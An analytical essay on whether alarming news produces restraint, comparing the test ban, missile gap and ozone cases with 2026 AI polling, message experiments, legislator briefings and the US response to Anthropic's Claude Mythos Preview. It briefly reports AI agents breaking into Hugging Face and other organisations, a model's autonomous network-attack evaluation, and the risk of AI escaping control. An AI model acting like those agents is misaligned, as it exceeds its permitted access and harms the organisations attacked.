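In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Leaving out underground tests avoided the argument about inspections, because instruments outside a country's borders could detect the other tests. Fear of fallout can't explain the timing by itself, because it was already intense in April 1959, when the United States proposed an atmospheric ban that the Soviet Union turned down.

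One change was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. China was also developing a bomb. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on it to stop, and his negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese. An essay in The New York Review of Books questions whether public opinion alone would have produced the treaty, and credits the missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage.

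Fear of fallout and ease of detection are hard to separate as explanations of what the treaty covered. The tests that alarmed the public were also the ones that instruments could detect from a distance, partly for the same reason, since radioactive dust drifts across borders. Giving either explanation all the credit would overstate the evidence, but the history of the talks suggests that public concern kept a ban on the agenda for years, and that the failure to agree on inspections decided which tests it left out.

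Testing moved underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. The United States tested more often in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, though the earlier period included the testing moratorium. France and China never signed. China carried out 22 more atmospheric tests after its first, and France carried out 50.

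The treaty was still a success for public health, because it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done most of it. A 2001 American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty did little to limit nuclear weapons, and the physicist Bernard Feld called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

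The public also lost interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in 1964 and disbanded. Boyer's explanations include better relations with the Soviet Union and the fact that underground tests were out of sight. The treaty may have weakened demand for a stronger agreement by removing the part of the problem that people could see.

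### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. Americans had good reason to believe in both achievements, but they drew the wrong conclusion about how many missiles would follow. Khrushchev encouraged this mistake with boasts from 1957 onward, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun.

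American intelligence had almost no way to check. Estimates for 1961 varied enormously:

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, August 1958 | possibly 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest |
| Joint estimate, early 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| Air Force, 1960 | about 200 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 by mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | no more than 25 |
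| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The early 1960 figure comes from the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate*. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* compares the armed services' estimates and points out that the highest came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large enemy threat because it would operate most of the missiles built in response. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave estimates that were far closer to the truth but still too high by a factor of more than ten.

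These estimates were secret, so the public learned of them through leaks and politicians. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* later conceded that the agency had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects but denied that the estimates had caused the crisis. It blamed the shock of the Soviet successes and people who compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. Eisenhower's opponents used the supposed gap against him, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

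The American government reacted quickly, starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes and paying for more science education. The first American intercontinental missiles were in place by 1959, and America soon led in missile programmes, though few people knew it.

Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel spying for the West corrected American overestimates of the Soviet long-range missile force in 1961. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, had already said in February that there was no sign of a large Soviet effort to build such missiles, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. The correction exposed Khrushchev's bluff and gave the government a better basis for choosing which weapons to buy. But the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Military planning and politics contributed to that number,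 as did the original scare.

Trying to find out the truth also set back arms control. Eisenhower suspended U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly to leave room for arms control, then resumed them under pressure to settle the missile question. The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Negotiators had recently narrowed their differences on a test ban, but the incident ended the chance of an agreement at that month's summit in Paris.

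Sputnik spurred missile building, but it also helped restraint indirectly. Eisenhower responded by giving scientists a larger role in the White House, and some of them became the strongest advocates of a test ban inside the government.

### The ozone hole

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in 1974. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

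Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at ground level and more skin cancer.

This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Many American consumers still stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most such sprays. Pumps and other propellants were cheap replacements. CFCs remained in use for refrigeration and other purposes, and most European governments saw no need for a similar ban.

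In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of about 7%. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4% in 1984. Each revision would have given a government waiting for a stable figure a reason to delay. In March 1985 the Vienna Convention committed its members to research and sharing information but set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. NASA's satellite data confirmed it, and the images let the public see it as a hole over Antarctica.

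Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, just over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. They had good evidence for how CFCs could destroy ozone, but no proof that CFCs had caused the hole. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or something else was responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions and relied on forecasts of global ozone loss. It must still have been on their minds, and it made the general warning harder to dismiss. Two weeks after the signing, scientists reported that flights through the hole had found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, which was strong evidence that CFCs were responsible.

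Industry had changed its position by then. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it judged that evidence itself. It fought regulation for years and cut back its search for substitutes when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 DuPont and an American industry group accepted the idea of international limits. American companies had already lost most of the spray market and faced possible further rules at home, so they wanted their foreign competitors regulated too. DuPont also believed that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, days after an international scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

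The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. Countries that stayed out would lose trade, since members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs were to follow. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members ran less risk of losing a market to outsiders.

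The protocol also required regular reviews of the science, and members tightened the limits as evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs in developed countries by 2000, then brought the date forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every country eventually joined.

Compliance was comparatively easy to check. Few companies made CFCs, governments reported production and trade, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 those measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

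### What separated the three outcomes

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| | Fallout | Missile gap | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the news was about | A shared danger | A rival's lead | A shared danger |
| Personal harm | Radioactivity in milk and teeth | A possible future attack | Skin cancer, mostly in the future |
| Verification | Cheap above ground, hard below | Very hard before satellites | Fairly cheap |
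| Substitute | Underground tests | None that seemed adequate | Other chemicals and methods |
| Outcome | Partial ban | Build-up | Phase-out |

Three cases can't show which condition matters most, particularly since the favourable conditions tend to occur together. They do make it doubtful that alarm is enough to produce restraint, because Sputnik caused plenty of alarm without leading to restraint. They also suggest that restraint doesn't require proof of past harm. In 1987 nobody could point to a person whose skin cancer came from CFCs, but people understood the danger and could afford to act on it.

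News about AI describes both a shared danger and a rival's lead, so people could respond as they did to the ozone hole or as they did to Sputnik. Someone who reads that AI is speeding up its own development may worry about losing control of it or about another country getting there first. AI differs from the Sputnik case because the missile gap did not exist, whereas a rival in AI may really be close. AI developers can also test each other's products, while American officials had to photograph missile sites from space. And AI earns money, so a company has reasons to build it even without a rival.

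The fallout comparison is weakest on personal harm. Parents could read that nuclear tests were putting strontium-90 into children's teeth, and the treaty stopped those tests. The AI incidents of 2026, such as the hack of Hugging Face, mostly harmed organisations, and the disasters that worry researchers most haven't happened. People harmed by AI in other ways, such as losing a job, may want protection from existing systems rather than slower development of new ones.

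Verification is also harder for AI. An atmospheric explosion scatters evidence that other countries can collect, but an improvement in a training method doesn't. The effect of the 1963 test ban is a closer parallel. The ban moved explosions underground, and a limit on releasing models to the public might similarly lead developers to keep their best systems for internal use. The public would then see less of the danger even if development continued at the same speed.

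The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the most encouraging precedent, but more capable AI has no existing substitute. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another and keep its customers. A safer AI system would be a substitute only if it did the work about as well. Developers could at least keep selling their existing models under an agreement to slow development, so they would give up less than under a ban without replacements. Trade measures might also work if the countries that make advanced chips agreed to deny them to countries outside the agreement. But members of the Montreal Protocol made up most of the market, which let them put pressure on countries that stayed out. An AI agreement without either the United States or China would lack that advantage.

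The test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but the American missile programmes sped up soon after Sputnik. Ozone negotiators could start with a limit that was too weak and strengthen it later, because the damage built up gradually and the ozone layer could recover. If AI development accelerates as quickly as the most alarming forecasts suggest, there may be no time to strengthen a weak first agreement.

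## What voters and legislators do when they are told about AI progress

In the arms control debates that Graham studied, public support above 70% deterred opponents from resisting. American support for rules on AI is well above that level. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Congress still had not passed a law limiting how fast companies could develop AI.

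One possible explanation is that the poll measured agreement but not salience, which is how high voters rank an issue among their concerns. A senator can safely ignore an 86% majority if those voters choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

### Slower, paused or stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the share who want it to stop depends heavily on the question. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48% thought developers should pause AI to reduce the risks and 31% thought they should carry on. Public First also polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and support for a pause across the six countries ranged from 45% to 51%, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

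Later that month Quinnipiac offered people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over full speed would probably choose something milder if it were offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found very few who wanted to stop AI completely.

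Support was much higher in an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause. Just under two-thirds of the Americans surveyed backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Support for stopping therefore ranges from "very few" to nearly two-thirds, and advocates can cite whichever figure supports their case. The polls agree much more on slowing down, which is closer to what the pacing proposals would do.

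Campaigners also commission polls on specific rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted powerful AI systems to have an off switch. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative in the survey. The institute favours such standards and chose the alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found similar support.

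Polls give mixed results on whether voters put caution about AI ahead of competition with China. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 80% of registered voters polled in December 2025 preferred a careful approach to AI, and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that the 1,741 registered voters it polled in February generally chose rules over keeping America's lead. But most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and nearly half of Trump's voters in the Politico poll didn't want to fall behind other countries even if staying ahead was risky.

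Many Americans apparently want AI to slow down and also want to beat China. Only a limit that also slowed China could give them both. In Graham's polls on nuclear testing, Americans preferred a mutual limit. Pollsters could find out whether they feel the same way about AI by asking about a limit that includes China and one that doesn't.

Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In the December Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In 2025, 97% of Americans told Gallup that AI safety should be subject to rules, but about as many wanted companies to write shared rules (53%) as wanted the government to write them (54%). The companies' share is surprisingly high, since 74% in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the people who run them. Legislators can learn from these polls that voters want rules,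 but little about what to put in a bill.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

The disclosures of summer 2026 are a rough test of whether alarming news changes opinion. In July and August, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. During the same two months, employees of AI companies published a letter asking the government to prepare to slow AI down. Amodei's essay followed in September.

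Several pollsters asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Fox News asked this in January, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and YouGov (2026) polled for The Economist in May. The newest figures are from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

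| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The October figure is lower than May's and almost the same as February's. Results also vary with the pollster and the question format. Pew's results include 16% who were not sure. Among Pew respondents with an opinion, 75% thought that AI was advancing too quickly. The table therefore can't show a small change, but it would probably show a surge in alarm over the summer.

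Quinnipiac provides a cleaner comparison because it asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in late September. The Quinnipiac University Poll reached 1,397 adults by phone in March. The September sample was 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. With samples of that size, the real change since March could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three.

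The big shift came before the summer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Personal experience and worry about work could explain why opinion worsened at least as well as anything METR or the companies published. Some of the shift also came from people forming an opinion, as the share without one fell from 18% to 11%.

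The summer's news may still have affected some people. A question about daily life may miss a growing fear of losing control of AI. In the same September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result to show whether that figure had risen. News can also change how strongly people feel without changing which answer they choose.

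The gap between the parties may be growing. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats still thought so, but only about half of Republicans did. Trump had opposed slowing AI between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him, or the two pollsters may have reached different Republicans. If the gap is real, it matters more to Congress than the national average does, because a limit that one party rejects is much harder to pass and keep.

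### How high voters rank AI

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many gave the same importance to protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to weigh AI against issues outside AI, so their answers don't establish that AI is a salient issue for them.

When people have to rank AI against other problems, they have ranked it low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates the events of 2026, and AI may have risen in the ranking since.

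There are signs that AI has become an election issue, though mostly through opposition to data centres. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed having one in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. Blocking data centres could slow AI by limiting computing power, but a developer can satisfy voters who are worried about their bills by paying for its own power plant, and their opposition then no longer limits computing power.

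### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid the problem of overlapping news by randomly assigning what each participant sees. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

Each participant in the treatment groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ only in content.

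The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, which is 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, as critics of the AI safety movement have argued. They found no consistent sign of this. In one study the headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 on the ten-point scale, but the effect didn't appear in the next study. In every group people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

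This is mildly good news for campaigners, since warnings about extinction raise concern about that risk and seem to do little to reduce other concerns. But the article concentrates on how capable people thought AI was and how likely and serious they thought its risks were, although Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and invited some to sign a petition. Someone whose answer moves a quarter of a point on a five-point scale hasn't necessarily become more willing to support a limit on AI.

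Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to being told that advanced AI may arrive soon. In March 2024 they gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would match human abilities, ranging from 2026 to 2060, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reported that people who read earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change their view of when job losses would happen or their support for government help such as retraining.

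Moving the forecast date for human-level AI by more than three decades barely changed what people wanted from the government, which counts against the hope that short timelines will produce demand for restraint. But the experiment is a limited test of that hope because it asked about help for workers, and someone could care little about retraining programmes while supporting a slowdown. In early 2024, a forecast of human-level AI by 2026 may also have seemed too far-fetched to act on. People who have since watched AI take over part of their job might respond differently to the same forecast.

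Trippenbach and colleagues tested message themes on 1,063 respondents to see which might move people to act. They found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

They suggest several reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die. People also find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Finally, they underestimate exponential growth, which is a particular problem for disclosures about pace. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two, but a reader who hears "every four months" may picture much slower growth.

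The message test is better evidence for the ranking than for these explanations, which come mostly from research on other subjects, such as conversations with cancer patients. Campaigners against nuclear weapons talked about mass death for decades and still drew crowds. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract to the public at the time, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. That fits the history of fallout, and it suggests that warnings about extinction could become more effective if AI caused a disaster people could picture.

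A larger British trial also found that extinction was the least mobilising message. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index that set the most mobilising harm, damage to the environment, at 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of demand than a poll answer, although signing takes only a few seconds. The two studies disagree about the best message, which may differ between countries or depend on how researchers measure willingness to act.

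Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, conclude that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. They argue that concern about those harms will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. There is some precedent for a narrow harm leading to a broad law. The death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had viewed material about suicide on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than that kind of material.

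A remedy for an everyday harm may not slow AI development at all. A legislature can ban companion chatbots for children, and a developer can comply while training its next model as fast as before. Voters who mobilised to protect children would have what they asked for and might lose interest, as much of the public did after the test ban.

These experiments also used headlines and forecasts rather than the kinds of disclosure that METR and the companies make, such as measurements. A better test would show some participants METR's chart or the account of the Hugging Face hack, then ask them about a specific limit and its costs. It would also contact them again a few weeks later, because a campaign that needs years can't rely on a change of opinion that fades in days.

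### Whether alarms wear out

People who hear repeated warnings may stop listening, especially if the predicted disaster doesn't happen. If that is happening with AI, each new disclosure will have less effect than the last, and campaigners who publish early will have used up the public's attention before they need it.

Polls so far show little sign that concern is falling. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, taken shortly after the first open letter calling for a pause, in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, a similar share thought AI was moving too fast, though the questions differ. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, worry rose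 13 points.

Figures on concern about losing control of AI are harder to reconcile. Trippenbach and colleagues cite various polls in which concern held steady at around 60%. Some campaigners have circulated figures, attributed to the same Seismic Foundation, showing a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. A fall that large would be strong evidence of fatigue, but it is hard to reconcile with the 73% who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival, or with the 54% who told the same pollster in May 2023 that AI would threaten humanity (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 2023). The 2023 question made people choose between threatening humanity and helping it, so the 54% and 73% figures don't establish a rise either.

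Saturation explains the 2026 polls better than fatigue does. If most people inclined to worry about AI already do, another alarming report will not change the percentages, even if nobody has tired of the subject. This is only slightly better for campaigners, because more publicity would add few supporters. Their remaining task would be to get existing supporters to act.

Fatigue may also reduce people's attention to AI before it changes their opinions. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People who had ignored general warnings responded to a particular death, so they can't have been too tired of AI to pay attention to it.

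False alarms are a more serious worry than repetition. If someone says that AI may escape control within six months, the public will see fairly soon whether they were right, which isn't true of a prediction for 2060. Governments acted on ozone loss even though the estimates rose and fell for a decade, but those estimates came from scientific academies and never specified a month. Polls can't yet show how the public will treat AI researchers whose predicted dates pass, because the dates in the most dramatic predictions of November 2026 haven't arrived.

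### Briefings for legislators

Campaigners can also go directly to legislators, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed changes in American policy with the views of different groups. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence, while business groups and the affluent had a good deal. Later researchers pointed out that average and affluent Americans usually want the same thing, so average citizens often get their way even if they aren't the cause. Still, a legislator who understands the issue may help campaigners more than many voters who mildly agree when polled.

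ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried this most systematically. Its small team had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed a public statement that warned about superintelligent AI and called on the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That is an impressive result for so few staff, and it suggests that politicians don't dismiss talk of extinction as readily as the message tests imply, perhaps because a meeting, unlike a headline, allows time for questions.

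The signatures are still weak evidence that briefings change minds. Politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Signing also carried little political risk, particularly for members of the governing Labour Party, which had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Some signatories sit in the House of Lords and do not answer to voters. The two houses have roughly 1,400 members, so the supporters remain a small minority, and the government's AI bill has stalled.

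ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by randomizing the order in which it meets the parliamentarians who accept an invitation. If those already briefed signed far more often than those still waiting, prior sympathy alone couldn't explain the difference. Votes and amendments would be a harder test than signatures, but British politicians have had no bill on frontier AI to vote on.

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has warned for years that AI could escape human control, briefed members of Congress. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Sanders had already appeared in public with Hinton to discuss AI's dangers in November 2025 and called for a moratorium on new data centres a month later, so the bill should not be credited to the briefing. Better evidence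 of the briefing's effect would be a member who dropped an earlier opposition to restrictions and cited Hinton's arguments as the reason. The stated reason matters because Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face reports came out within weeks of the briefing and could also have changed minds.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that AI could endanger everyone. This audience was less self-selected, because the Council's members attend whatever the subject. But diplomats speak on instructions from their governments, so even a delegate who found the speeches convincing couldn't have agreed to anything on the spot. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

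The American position did not change. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times still described Trump as opposed to slowing AI because he feared China would gain an advantage. His government had plenty of information, since the companies whose leaders addressed the Council are American and have offices in Washington.

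## Claude Mythos Preview and the American government's response, April to July 2026

Trump's government had moved much faster in the spring of 2026, when it learned that an unreleased AI model could break into computer systems. Until then it had shown little interest in AI safety. Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI on his first day in office, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials commonly believed that fears about AI were greatly overstated. By the end of June 2026, the government had restricted access to two companies' newest models but had not limited the development of any model.

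### What Anthropic disclosed

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

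Anthropic described flaws in detail only after the software's makers had fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Attackers cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the details in April.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

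The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In follow-up tests, the AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview in April. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but a rival had clearly come close within weeks. Holding back one model could therefore give defenders only a little extra time.

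### From a bank meeting to an executive order

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of major American banks to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out".

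The Treasury and other agencies were also interested in getting access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified systems, soon had access, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

In late April, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials had security concerns and thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

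Administration officials disagreed about whether to go further. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that after Hassett suggested future models might need approval "just like an FDA drug", other officials quickly played this down. In May, Trump postponed signing an executive order. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned him that even voluntary testing would become licensing in practice. Drafts of the order gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, but the final version gave it 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

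Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government test these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

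The NSA's benchmark is classified, so voters may never see the results. A public warning had led to an arrangement in which the government would learn more about dangerous models but the public might not. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the government. The White House had opposed adding 70 in April, so it had evidently become more comfortable with wider use by organisations that met security requirements.

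### Amodei's case for binding rules

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for going much further than the order. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell exactly how. A law written then might have required pointless tests while missing the real threat. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort of complying. It therefore supported state laws that make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to decide what to regulate.

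Amodei thinks Mythos Preview ended this stage by demonstrating a danger that had only been predicted. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Independent experts would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

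The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and its developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The rules would be binding, enforced by fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

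The argument is strongest for cyberattacks. Amodei writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind, so he is asking legislators to accept proof of one danger as grounds for regulating others. That is reasonable if the same general improvement in AI drives all of them, but people who demanded proof in 2024 can still demand it for the other dangers. Waiting for a demonstration also works only when the demonstration does little damage. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's abilities in its own tests, but a model might escape human control before anyone has clear proof that one can.

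The proposal wouldn't necessarily slow development even if Congress adopted it. A company that can't release a model could still use it internally to build the next one. The threat of a blocked release might make developers more careful, and lost revenue might leave them less to spend on research. But Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead and deny advanced chips to their adversaries, and he didn't call for pacing until September.

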